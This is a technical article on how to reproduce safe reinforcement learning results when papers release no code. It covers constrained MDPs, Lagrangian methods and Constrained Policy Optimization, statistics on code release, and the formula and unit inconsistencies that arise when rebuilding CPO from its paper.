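# Reproducing safe reinforcement learning results when no code is released

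## Constrained reinforcement learning and the meaning of reproduction

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At every step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action, and receives a number, the reward, that measures progress on the task. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network to increase the total reward over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish). An agent guided only by reward takes whatever shortcut increases it. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of simulated safety tasks, plots the path of one such agent, which cut straight through the danger zones on its way from goal to goal.

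Safe reinforcement learning pairs the reward with a second number, the cost, which counts unsafe events such as collisions. The aim is to find a policy that earns as much reward as possible while keeping its cost under a limit. Many papers in the field don't come with the code that produced their results, so a reader who wants to check a result, or compare a new algorithm with it, has to rebuild the algorithm from the text. It is hard to judge whether the rebuilt version agrees with the paper, first because the answer depends on what the field means by a safe policy.

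### The constrained problem

The obvious way to make an agent careful is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each unsafe event, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred cost for leaving a safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot pursued the reward and incurred very high costs. With a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) argues more generally that a designer cannot work out before training which weight corresponds to a given safety requirement.

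The usual answer is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which keeps the two quantities apart. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a task. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. The constrained version adds a cost function and a limit. The problem is then to

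maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Here π stands for the policy, J_R(π) for its expected total reward, J_C(π) for its expected total cost, and d for the cost limit. "Expected" means averaged over all the episodes that the policy might produce, given the randomness in the starting position, the surroundings and the policy's own choices. Achiam and colleagues shrink the contribution of later steps by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, so that J_C(π) is the expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …, where cₜ is the cost t steps after the start. Ray and colleagues add up the costs of a fixed-length episode without discounting. A task can have several costs, each with its own limit, but the experiments in both papers use only one.

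The limit applies to the average cost, so single episodes can exceed it. If d = 25, a policy with a cost of 0 in three episodes out of four and 100 in the fourth satisfies the constraint exactly, though few people would call it safe. For this reason, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, separately report a "catastrophe rate", the share of episodes whose cost exceeds four times the limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, catalogue seven common definitions, including stricter ones that require the total cost to stay within the limit with probability 1 or the cost to stay within it at every step. They attribute the popularity of the expected total partly to its having the same form as the reward, which allows existing theory and algorithms to carry over.

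### Two families of algorithms

Lagrangian methods turn the constrained problem back into an ordinary one. They subtract the cost from the reward, as a fixed penalty would, but the weight on the cost, the multiplier λ, changes during training. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, and the algorithm compares the average cost with the limit. It raises the multiplier if the cost is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, if the cost is below. The policy then takes a learning step under the new weight, and the cycle repeats. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the multiplier as the "price" of a violation. Almost any reinforcement learning algorithm can serve as the base. PPO-Lagrangian, the version most often used as a baseline, adds a multiplier to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO),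 a standard algorithm that does not account for cost.

The Lagrange multiplier adjusts only after the agent has incurred a high cost. Achiam and colleagues point out that a Lagrangian method guarantees a safe policy only once training has converged. Their four-legged robot, trained with such a method, stayed roughly within the cost limit until about the 350th round of training, when it learned to run. Its cost then shot up faster than the multiplier could adjust.

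Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues proposed instead, is a trust-region method. It limits how far one update can move the policy, because data gathered by the old policy predict the behaviour only of policies close to it. Within that limit, CPO looks for the update that most increases the reward while still being expected to keep the cost under d. If there is none, it takes a step that only reduces the cost. Before accepting a step, CPO checks it against the sampled data and shortens it until it passes. CPO also puts a weight on the cost, but computes that weight from scratch at every update.

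CPO's theory allows each update to exceed the cost limit by a bounded amount, and its implementation approximates several quantities that the theory treats as exact. In the 2017 experiments, CPO kept the cost close to the limit while the Lagrangian method oscillated around it. Two years later, in Safety Gym's experiments, Lagrangian methods kept to the limit more reliably than CPO.

### Safety Gym

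Ray and colleagues, then at OpenAI, released Safety Gym in 2019 to give the field a common set of tasks. It has three simulated robots: Point, which turns and drives on a flat surface; Car, which has two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which walks on four legs. The three tasks are reaching a goal, pressing the correct button, and pushing a box to a goal. Every combination of robot and task has three levels of difficulty. Level 0 contains nothing unsafe and is for debugging. Levels 1 and 2, eighteen environments in all, add things to avoid: circles on the ground that the robot must not enter, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons, and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at random at the start of each episode, so an agent cannot memorise a route.

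The cost in these experiments is as plain as a cost can be. It is 1 at any step on which the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise, however many things go wrong at once. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the limit at d = 25. A policy therefore counts as safe if it spends, on average, at most 25 steps in 1,000, or 2.5% of its time, in violation. They trained the Point and Car agents for 10 million steps and the Doggo agents for 100 million, with three seeds each. (A seed is the number that fixes the randomness of one training run.)

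Safety Gym supplies the costs and leaves the cost limit, d, to the system designer, but 25 has become a common choice. Tomilin and colleagues use it for all eight of their tasks, and Tetteh and Fleming use it even in a driving simulator. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls 25 the "native cost limit" of Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, while *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to 0 on the same suite. A report of "constraint satisfied" therefore means very little without the value of d.

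### Rerun, reimplementation, replication

The word "reproduce" covers at least three activities. A rerun executes the original code to see whether it gives the reported numbers. A reimplementation runs a new program, written from the published description, on the same task. A replication in a new setting tests the paper's central claim on robots, tasks or simulators that the paper did not use.

The literature has no agreed names for the different kinds of reproduction. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, use "reproducibility" for a rerun by a different team and place reimplementation under "replicability". *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), the report on a reproducibility programme at the NeurIPS conference, uses "robust" for work whose results hold up when it is reimplemented. *What is Reproducibility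 in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) calls reimplementation "independent reproducibility". A claim that a result "reproduces" is hard to interpret without knowing which meaning its author intends.

Rerunning the published program can show that it produces the published numbers, and rerunning it with new seeds can show whether those numbers depended on a lucky run. A rerun cannot show that the program does what the paper describes, because a bug that produced the original result will produce it again. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) likewise notes that rerunning the same code on the same data makes the same result more likely, but that the result may still be wrong.

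Reimplementing a method from its paper tests the paper's description. If an independent program reaches the same numbers, the description was sufficient and the effect probably comes from the algorithm, since two teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. This evidence is weaker if the second team kept adjusting its program until it matched the published figure. A failure is much harder to interpret because the new program may contain an error, the paper may have omitted an important detail, or the original result may have been wrong, and without the original code nobody can easily tell these apart.

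Implementation details can greatly affect results. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, ran five public implementations of PPO on 56 games. Three of them beat human performance in half of their trials, and the other two did so in fewer than 15%. The differences came mostly from small inconsistencies in the code. In a pilot with another algorithm, for instance, one library began to reduce the agent's random exploration immediately and another waited until much later in training. Hundal and colleagues then repeated a published study with a different implementation of one of its algorithms, and two of the three outcomes they tested flipped. The developers of the PPO implementations could check their code against the original program, which is public, but a team working from a paper alone has no such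 reference.

A replication in a new setting tests whether the claim holds more widely. It gives little evidence about whether the original numbers were right, because any gap might come from the setting. Tomilin and colleagues provide a rare case where the gap is small enough to inspect. They wrote their own PPO-Lagrangian for a new physics simulator and compared it with an existing library's version in Safety-Gymnasium, on a task with the same four-legged robot and the same speed limit. Both versions ended with a reward near 3,000 and a cost that hovered around 25. However, one reached its final reward after about 1.0 million steps and the other after about 1.9 million, and the new version overshot the limit less during training. Someone who cared only about the final policy would call this a success, but someone who cared about safety during training might not.

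### Why a safety result is harder to match

An ordinary reinforcement learning result is one score, and a reimplementation that comes within a few per cent of it is a good reproduction. A safety result has two numbers, reward and cost, and matching one is little evidence of matching the other. Tomilin and colleagues varied a single PPO setting, the clip range, which limits how much one update can change the policy. On a box-pushing task, lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of PPO-Lagrangian from 25.3 to 81.2, while the cost only rose from 24.6 to 24.9. A team that guessed 0.3 when the original paper used 0.1 would nearly match the paper's cost but get only about a third of its reward.

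A low cost can also mean that the agent does very little. Tetteh and Fleming found that their method cut the catastrophe rate in heavy simulated traffic from 31.6% to 19.4%. But 28.6% of the method's episodes had zero cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% for plain PPO-Lagrangian, so part of the gain may come from cars that barely drove.

The cost limit can also make a small difference change a result from safe to unsafe. Suppose a paper reports a cost of 24 against a limit of 25, and a reimplementation with the same reward gives 27. The difference is three steps in a thousand. A gap of the same relative size (12.5%) in a score might go unremarked, but here it puts the reimplementation over the limit. Under the ranking rule that Ray and colleagues propose, every agent that breaks the limit is strictly worse than every agent that keeps it, so the reimplementation ranks below a robot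 that never moves.

Near misses of this kind are common because caution usually reduces reward, so the best permitted policy tends to incur as much cost as the limit allows. A small error in either direction then determines whether the algorithm passes. On the easiest goal-reaching task in CRAX, the FOCOPS algorithm earned the highest reward, 37.2, but failed with a cost of 25.1. PPO-Lagrangian had the best result among the safe methods, with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. At the middle level of difficulty, a variant of PPO-Lagrangian with a more elaborate multiplier update failed four of the eight tasks, by margins between 0.2 and 1.5. It would have passed all eight with a tolerance of 2.

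Differences of this size are often smaller than the noise. If the cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 30, an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 3, so costs of 24 and 27 are statistically indistinguishable. Results also vary between training runs. Across the CRAX tasks, the 95% confidence interval around a final score, reward or cost, extended on average 40% to either side of the mean with three seeds and 22% with five. For a cost of 25, the five-seed interval would run from about 19.5 to 30.5. The interval was much narrower on the easiest tasks, at around 5% with ten seeds. Tetteh and Fleming trained two sets of agents with the same effective configuration, and their catastrophe rates still differed by 7 to 8 percentage points, more than half the improvement the paper reports.

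Ray and colleagues relax their rule when averaging over many environments, asking only that the violation be zero or "within noise of zero". That seems the sounder standard for a single task too, but it requires reporting how large the noise is.

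## How many safe reinforcement learning papers come without code

The closest thing to a census of safe reinforcement learning papers and their code is *Safe-Reinforcement-Learning-Baselines* (chauncygu, 2022), a GitHub list of papers. Shangding Gu (chauncygu) maintains it as a companion to a survey Gu wrote with several colleagues. Each entry gives a paper's title, where it appeared, and either a "Code" link or the words "Not Find Code".

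The part of the list that deals with single agents has 177 entries, and 124 of them (70%) carry the label "Not Find Code". The share varies a good deal by period:

| Year of paper | Entries | "Not Find Code" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–2016 | 31 | 28 | 90% |
| 2017–2019 | 43 | 29 | 67% |
| 2020–2021 | 52 | 30 | 58% |
| 2022–2025 | 51 | 37 | 73% |
| All | 177 | 124 | 70% |

(Two entries have no year, and the table places them by their position in the list.)

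The rise after 2021 may come partly from how the list grew. Gu opened the repository in February 2022, and 19 of the 51 entries for 2022–2025 are preprints from 2022. Sixteen of those 19 have no code. Authors often hold back their code until a paper is accepted, so an entry written when the preprint came out can easily be out of date. Without those preprints, the share of 2022–2025 papers without code is 66%, still higher than in the two years before.

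A much shorter part of the list covers tasks with several agents. Six of its eight entries have no code, and the other two link to a repository of Gu's own.

### Errors in the labels

Four papers appear twice in the single-agent part, two of them with opposite labels. *Trial without Error*, a 2018 paper on human overseers who block an agent's dangerous actions, has "Not Find Code" in one entry and a link in another. *Safe and Balanced* is listed without code as a 2024 preprint but with code as a 2025 journal article, perhaps because the code was released in between and nobody corrected the older entry. Merging the duplicates leaves 120 of 173 papers without code, or 69%, so the duplicates barely affect the total.

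Wrong labels are a bigger problem. Gu's list gives Sauté RL, a method that lets the agent observe how much of its safety budget remains, the label "Not Find Code". But *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses Sauté as a baseline and links to a Huawei repository as Sauté's original implementation. It also links to original code for CPPO, an algorithm that limits how bad the worst outcomes can be on average, and Gu's entry for the CPPO paper has the same label. These are the only two of the paper's baselines in the list, and both labels were mistaken or out of date. Two cases are too few to estimate an error rate, especially since researchers tend to pick baselines that have public code, but they suggest that a fair number of the other 122 labels are wrong too.

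Some of the "Code" links are also misleading. Of the 53, 14 lead to folders in Gu's own repository, and it is not always clear whose program a folder contains. The link for CPO leads to a folder called "safety-starter-agents", the name of the baseline programs that OpenAI released with Safety Gym two years after the CPO paper. The link for *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* leads to a program by Amey Agrawal, who was not an author of the paper. A "Code" label therefore means that someone has written a program for the algorithm, but not that a reader can rerun the paper's experiments.

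A missing link also means little when a paper has nothing to run. Judging by their titles, roughly twenty of the entries without code are mainly mathematical. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* is one, and several others prove bounds on how much data a method needs. Excluding twenty such papers would lower the share of papers without code only to about 66%.

Where a paper appeared makes more difference. The list has 29 entries since 2020 from the main programmes of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three largest machine learning conferences, and 14 of them (48%) have code. About ten of the other 15 look mainly theoretical, so roughly three in four of the papers at these conferences that propose an algorithm and test it have public code. The other 74 entries since 2020 come from other conferences, journals, workshops or preprint servers, and 22 of them (30%) have code. Many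 of these 74 are about robotics or control engineering, where releasing code seems to be less common.

### Learning-based control

A count made in May 2026 supports that impression. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reviews a neighbouring field that overlaps with safe reinforcement learning and uses machine learning to design controllers for physical systems while trying to keep them stable and safe. Its lead authors organised a series of invited sessions at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control, and they found that 38 of the 182 papers in the series from 2016 to 2025 (20.9%) had released code.

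The search for code began with the links to GitHub and project pages in each paper's abstract. It then covered GitHub repositories whose README mentions the paper's preprint number, and the repositories were checked by hand to confirm that they existed. The search misses a link that appears only in the body of a paper, unless the repository's README mentions the preprint number.

The omission could be large. An earlier count that searched only abstracts found code for 20% of the 2024 papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, while Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, searched the full text and found it for around 50%. The second search by Schoellig and colleagues should have recovered some of the missing repositories, so 20.9% is probably too low, but by less than that comparison suggests. The sample is also small, and the organisers chose the sessions, so it may not represent control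 research in general.

### Rates at the large conferences

Whether safe reinforcement learning is unusual depends on how often other machine learning papers come with code. Two studies from 2026 each used language models to look for code in more than 55,000 papers. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) covered five conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, from 2014 to 2024. Among papers with experiments, the share that documented open code rose from 13% to 69%.

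Hicsonmez and colleagues got lower numbers because they applied a stricter test, which makes their count more useful to someone who hopes to rerun an experiment. Their program extracted every link from a paper, picked the one most likely to lead to its code, tried to download the repository, and checked whether it contained anything for training or testing a model. Of all the papers accepted by NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2024, 49% passed. Part of the gap arises because Coakley and colleagues left out theoretical papers, about 8% of their collection, and because the two studies cover partly different conferences. But many of the links that Hicsonmez and colleagues followed were dead, and some repositories held only a short introductory file. They note that it is easy to find repositories that have promised "code coming soon" for a year or more.

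The table gives the percentage of accepted papers with public code, calculated from the counts that Hicsonmez and colleagues report.

| Conference | Any code, 2021 | Any code, 2024 | Any code, 2025 | Training code, 2024 | Training code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 38.4 | 50.9 | 49.3 | 47.1 | 36.4 |
| ICML | 31.3 | 43.7 | 44.5 | 40.2 | 39.4 |
| ICLR | 47.7 | 52.2 | 51.3 | 48.6 | 45.2 |

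The study reports a marked decline in code sharing in 2025 at every conference it covered, including two on computer vision. But the share of papers with code of any kind fell only slightly at NeurIPS and ICLR, and it rose slightly at ICML. Training code did become rarer at every conference. That matters more for reinforcement learning, where claims are usually about what happens when an agent trains, and code that only runs a finished policy cannot test them. The steep drop in training code at NeurIPS may be partly an artefact, because the number of links that the study's program failed to download more than doubled that year.

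The 48% in Gu's list for the same three conferences is therefore ordinary. Most of those 29 papers date from 2020 and 2021, when code was less common across the field, so safe reinforcement learning may even have been slightly ahead. The comparison is rough because Gu's list includes third-party code, while Hicsonmez and colleagues looked only for links to code in the papers themselves.

### What conferences ask for

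In 2019, NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist, a set of questions that authors answer about what their paper discloses. AAAI and IJCAI, two broader AI conferences, followed in 2021, and ICML in 2023. ICLR has invited authors to add an optional reproducibility statement since 2022.

The checklists probably did little to increase the release of code. Coakley and colleagues fitted trend lines to the years before and after each one. At NeurIPS, the share of papers with open code grew by 5.0 percentage points a year before the checklist and 4.9 after it. At ICLR, growth stopped after the conference introduced its optional statement. Across all five conferences, growth sped up after 2019, from 4.2 to 5.8 points a year, but the growth had begun well before anyone required a checklist. Coakley and colleagues attribute the improvement to a broader movement towards open science. They cannot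 rule out that the checklists helped, since nobody knows how the trend would have continued without them. They also could not control for authors choosing a conference partly by its rules.

Current NeurIPS rules allow papers without code. The checklist, as printed at the end of *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), has separate questions about reproducibility and code. The first is whether the paper, with or without code, discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results. Every submission must offer "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility", so a paper with a new algorithm should make clear how to reproduce it. Answering "no" will count against a paper with experiments. The second question is about open access to code and data, and "no" is an acceptable answer. Reviewers may not reject a paper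 merely for lacking code unless code is central to its contribution, as it would be for a new benchmark.

Wang and colleagues answer "not applicable" to both questions because their paper consists of proofs. It would count as another paper without code in a list like Gu's.

Other conferences have mostly similar policies. According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, ICLR encourages authors to submit code but does not require reviewers to read it. ICML considers whether code is available when it decides on papers, but reviewers may ignore the supplementary material that would contain it. VLDB, a database conference, requires code. NeurIPS only "strongly recommended" sharing code even for its 2026 track devoted to reproducibility papers.

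A safe reinforcement learning paper can therefore meet the NeurIPS rules with a written description of its algorithm. Reviewers have to judge whether the description is complete by reading it, since reimplementing and training the algorithm would take far longer than a review allows. If the description omits something important, the first person to notice will probably be someone who tries to reimplement the algorithm.

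### Finding the code that exists

For years, people usually looked for a paper's code on Papers with Code, a free index that linked papers to code and ranked results on common benchmarks. It shut down in July 2025, according to Coursera, but its data remain public. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, then added a section that links trending papers to their code.

By June 2026, a member of Hugging Face's open-source team had begun to rebuild the index. In *Reviving Papers with Code*, nielz_r describes using AI agents to read papers and compile the rankings, and checking the results personally. The new version then covered only prominent papers with leading results in areas such as language models and speech recognition, so it was little help to someone looking for the code of a four-year-old algorithm for constrained robots.

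Gu's list is also out of date. A copy of its record from late 2025 shows the last change in April 2025, and only one of its single-agent entries is dated 2025. To find code for recent safe reinforcement learning papers, a reader has to search GitHub, check the links in later papers, or write to the authors. Checking later papers can work, as Pan and colleagues' links for Sauté and CPPO show.

### Why authors withhold code

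There is little evidence about why authors don't release their code, and none of it is specific to safe reinforcement learning. Hicsonmez and colleagues give three common reasons, based on their experience in machine learning and computer vision. Authors say they have had no time to clean up the code, or that the person who wrote it has left. Companies may refuse to release it for legal or security reasons, or to slow down competitors.

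They reject the first two. They argue that if the code is a mess, the results may be unreliable too, and that preparing it for release should be part of the developer's job. Their reply to the companies is that if the paper contains enough information to rebuild the method, the company gains only a little time by keeping the code secret, and if it doesn't, the paper has little scientific value.

Authors also have something to gain from releasing code. In the same study, papers with public code averaged more than twice as many citations as papers without it. The code may not be the cause, since authors may be more willing to release code for their stronger papers. But a working program makes an algorithm much easier to use as a baseline, and Hicsonmez and colleagues know of researchers who refuse to compare their work with any paper that lacks one.

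A paper can in principle contain enough information to reproduce its results, yet a competent team may still need months to do it. How long withholding the code delays others depends on how much the paper leaves out. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is a good test case because its paper describes the algorithm in unusual detail.

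## Rebuilding Constrained Policy Optimization from its paper

The original code for CPO is public, although Gu's list links to a different program. Achiam and colleagues released it as a module for rllab, a research toolkit since succeeded by garage, and the README gives the command for one of the paper's five experiments. Anyone who wants CPO in newer software has to rewrite it. The paper provides a derivation, pseudocode, a closed-form solution with a proof, and a table of settings. But it leaves many details for the programmer to decide, and some of its formulas are consistent with each other only after a correction.

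### Data, advantages and critics

Each update starts by collecting data with the current policy for a fixed number of steps, 50,000 or 100,000 in the 2017 experiments, in episodes of 15 to 1,000 steps depending on the task. Achiam and colleagues list these numbers, along with the discount factor (0.995) and the shape of the policy network (two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units). For one task they give the episode length only as "50-65", without saying how to choose within the range.

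The program then estimates how useful and how dangerous each action was. The reward advantage of an action is the total reward expected after taking it, minus the total expected from the same state when the policy acts as usual. The cost advantage is the same difference for cost. The program can't observe either advantage directly, so it trains two more networks, the critics, to predict future reward and future cost from a given state. It then uses generalised advantage estimation (GAE) to combine these predictions with the rewards and costs recorded during the episode. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the mixture, and the estimate relies mostly on the critic when the setting is near 0 and mostly on later events in the episode when it is near 1.

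Achiam and colleagues set the GAE parameter to 0.95 for reward. For cost, they used 1 on the simple point robot and 0.5 on the four-legged and humanoid robots. On those larger robots, a value of 1 made the estimated cost gradient much too large, and CPO took unsafe steps. They also tried 0.92, which worked nearly as well as 0.5, so the exact value probably matters less than staying below 1. FSRL, a later library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, has a single GAE setting for CPO, with a default of 0.95.

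The missing details about how the cost critic was trained are a bigger gap. The appendix gives the network's shape but no optimiser, learning rate or number of training steps. FSRL takes 20 critic steps per update by default. A poor critic does the most damage when the GAE parameter is low, because the advantage then depends more on the critic's predictions. The paper used its lowest GAE value on the hardest robots.

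The original program also changed the cost before computing advantages, a step Achiam and colleagues call cost shaping. Another small network, with one hidden layer of 32 units, estimated the probability that the agent would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. The program added this probability to the cost, so the agent was penalised for approaching unsafe states as well as for entering them. The appendix describes this network more fully than it describes the critics, including its optimiser and its 10 or 25 training steps per update. Except on one task without cost shaping, the paper's main learning curves plot the enlarged cost, so a reimplementer's plots of the true cost are not directly comparable with them.

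### The problem inside each update

Let x stand for the change that the update makes to the network's parameters. CPO chooses x with the help of four estimates:

- g, the gradient of the reward. The predicted change in reward is gᵀx, the sum of each parameter's change multiplied by its effect on the reward.
- b, the gradient of the cost, so that bᵀx is the predicted change in cost.
- H, a matrix that measures how quickly the policy's behaviour changes as the parameters move. For small steps, ½xᵀHx approximates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, here the action probabilities of the old and new policies.
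- c = J_C − d, the gap between the current expected cost and the limit. It is positive when the policy is over the limit.

The update then solves a small problem:

maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

The first constraint keeps the predicted cost under the limit. The second is the trust region, whose size δ was 0.01 in every experiment.

Whether the problem has a solution depends on how much a single update can reduce the cost. The lowest value of bᵀx in the trust region is −√(2δs), where s = bᵀH⁻¹b, so one update can cut the predicted cost by at most √(2δs).

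**No permitted update can violate the constraint.** This happens when the policy is far enough under the limit that c is below −√(2δs). CPO then ignores the cost and takes the step x = √(2δ/q) H⁻¹g, where q = gᵀH⁻¹g. This is the update of Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the unconstrained algorithm from which CPO derives.

**The limit cuts through the trust region.** If c lies between −√(2δs) and √(2δs), some permitted updates satisfy the cost limit and others don't. When the TRPO step happens to satisfy it, that step is still the best one. Otherwise the best step lands exactly on the limit:

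x = α H⁻¹(g − νb), with α = √((2δ − c²/s) / (q − r²/s)) and ν = (c/α + r)/s,

where r = gᵀH⁻¹b measures how far reward and cost rise together. The number ν is the weight that CPO puts on the cost, its counterpart to the multiplier λ.

**No permitted update is safe.** If c is above √(2δs), even the largest possible cut in cost leaves the policy over the limit. CPO then takes a recovery step,

x = −√(2δ/s) H⁻¹b,

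which goes to the edge of the trust region in the direction that reduces cost fastest. The formula does not contain g, so the step can sacrifice any amount of reward. Achiam and colleagues justify it as a limiting case. As c rises towards √(2δs), the set of safe updates shrinks to a single point, and the recovery step is that point.

The paper solves the problem through its dual, an equivalent problem whose unknowns are the weights on the constraints. With one cost, the dual has only two unknowns, however many parameters the network has, and the appendix gives the solution in closed form. For several costs, the paper gives the general dual but no recovery rule, since all its experiments have one cost. It also does not cover batches without unsafe events, where b can be close to zero, which makes the formulas divide by a near-zero number. OmniSafe (2023), another library, handles this by taking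 the TRPO step when b is nearly zero and the cost is under the limit.

### The units of c

The cost constraint adds c to bᵀx, so both must be in the same units. In the paper they are, because the constraint multiplies the average cost advantage by 1/(1 − γ), or 200 when γ = 0.995, which converts an average per step into a discounted total. This factor is easy to omit because the paper defines b only as the "gradient of constraint i", and the pseudocode says only to estimate it from the data. With undiscounted costs, which Ray and colleagues used, the factor is roughly the length of the episode, 1,000 steps in Safety Gym. The programmer can multiply b by the factor or divide c by it.

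Suppose a policy has an average episode cost of 60 against a limit of 25, in episodes of 1,000 steps. For simplicity, assume H is the identity matrix and b, measured per step, has length 1. With δ = 0.01, the trust region allows any x with a length up to √0.02, or about 0.141, so one update can cut the cost by at most 0.141 per step. The policy exceeds the limit by 35 per episode, or 0.035 per step. This is well below the maximum cut, so CPO can return to the limit while still improving the reward.

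If the programmer forgets to divide, c is 35 rather than 0.035. No permitted update can cut the cost by 35, so the program takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward. It does this at every update that starts over the limit, even if the average cost is only 25.2. At a cost of 20, c is −5, so the whole trust region appears safe and the program takes the TRPO step, which ignores the cost. Outside a narrow band around 25, each update therefore accounts for either the reward or the cost, but not both.

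This error can be hard to see in a plot. A program that reduces cost whenever it is over the limit and increases reward whenever it is under may well produce a cost curve that hovers around 25. Logging which case each update falls into makes the error easier to see, because the middle case will almost never occur in such a program.

OmniSafe's source code contains this mismatch. It computes c as the average episode cost minus the limit, and b from the average cost advantage per step, without converting either to match the other's units. In the example, s would have to exceed 61,250 for the program to find a safe update, whereas 0.061 would be enough with c in the right units. The code records the case number of every update, so a user can check how often the middle cases arise.

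Advantage normalisation can cause a similar error. Many reinforcement learning programs subtract the batch average from the advantages and divide by their standard deviation. Achiam and colleagues don't mention doing so. This makes no difference for the reward, because multiplying g by a positive number does not change which x is best. For the cost, subtracting the average is also harmless, but dividing changes b but not c. If the cost advantages have a standard deviation of 0.1, b becomes ten times too large, and an update that should remove all the excess cost removes only a tenth of it. FSRL normalises advantages by default, while OmniSafe's guide to CPO lists separate switches for standardising rewards and costs.

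### Formulas that do not fit together

The paper uses two versions of the trust region. The main text defines it as ½xᵀHx ≤ δ, and the recovery step matches that definition. The dual in the main text and the closed-form solution in the appendix instead correspond to xᵀHx ≤ δ, without the half. Someone who copies each formula as printed gets full-length recovery steps, but ordinary steps about 30% shorter than ½xᵀHx ≤ δ allows. Replacing δ with 2δ in the closed-form solution, as OmniSafe does, corrects this.

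The sign of g also differs between the main text and the appendix. In the main text, g is the gradient of the reward, and the update maximises gᵀx. The appendix solves a minimisation problem, so its g must be the negative of the reward gradient. This also reverses the sign of r, so the appendix has ν = (c/α − r)/s where the main text's convention requires ν = (c/α + r)/s. Either convention works if the programmer uses it throughout.

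OmniSafe's code mixes the sign conventions of the paper's main text and appendix. It defines g as the reward gradient and adds the step to the parameters as in the main text, but computes ν with the appendix's minus sign. When reward and cost rise together, as they usually do near the cost limit, ν tends to be zero and the program takes the TRPO step.

The table shows how each slip changes one update. It extends the example with two parameters, where g = (1, 1), b = (1, 0) and c = 0.035. The last two columns give the predicted changes per step.

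| Program | Step x | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (−0.035, 0.137) | +0.102 | −0.035 |
| δ in place of 2δ | (−0.035, 0.094) | +0.059 | −0.035 |
| c per episode | (−0.141, 0) | −0.141 | −0.141 |
| Mixed signs | (0.100, 0.100) | +0.200 | +0.100 |

The first error only slows learning. Mixing the signs is much worse, because it raises the cost of a policy already over the limit. But OmniSafe rarely reaches the faulty formula, because the mismatched units send nearly every update into recovery or the plain TRPO step. Correcting only the units would let the sign error take effect. In this example, OmniSafe would then propose a step that raises the cost, and its final check would reject that step at every length, leaving the policy unchanged and still over the limit.

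### Solving for the step without the matrix

All these formulas contain H⁻¹, which is impractical to compute. The policy network for the four-legged robot has about 4,500 parameters, so its H has about 20 million entries, and modern networks are far larger. Like TRPO, CPO uses the conjugate gradient method, which finds H⁻¹g without storing H.

The method searches for the vector v that satisfies Hv = g, starting from v = 0 and a first direction. It multiplies H by that direction and uses the product to calculate how far to move v along the direction. It then picks a new direction that will not undo the progress already made, and repeats. Each round needs only one product of H with a vector, which the program can compute by differentiating the KL divergence twice. CPO runs the method once for g and once for b, then computes q, r and s from the two results.

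An exact answer could take as many rounds as there are parameters, but programs stop much sooner. By default, garage stops after 10. The paper specifies neither the number of rounds nor the damping. Damping is a small constant that programs add to the diagonal of H because the method breaks down if some direction has almost no curvature. The default damping is 0.00001 in garage's trust-region optimiser and 0.1 in FSRL's CPO. In a direction where the curvature is 0.001, garage's setting multiplies the gradient by about 990 and FSRL's by about 10, so the two programs could take quite different steps from the same data. OmniSafe has a setting that estimates H from only a fraction of the observations, which saves time but adds noise.

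### What the line search accepts

The calculated step relies on linear and quadratic approximations, so it may violate the constraints. A backtracking line search therefore recomputes the average advantages and the KL divergence under the proposed policy, and shortens the step until it passes.

Achiam and colleagues don't specify how much to shorten the step after each failed attempt or how many attempts to allow. The three later libraries all multiply the step by 0.8 each time, but FSRL allows 10 attempts, garage 15 and OmniSafe's CPO 20. The shortest steps they can try are therefore about 13%, 4% and 1.4% of the original, respectively. The paper also doesn't say what to do if every attempt fails, in which case OmniSafe leaves the policy unchanged.

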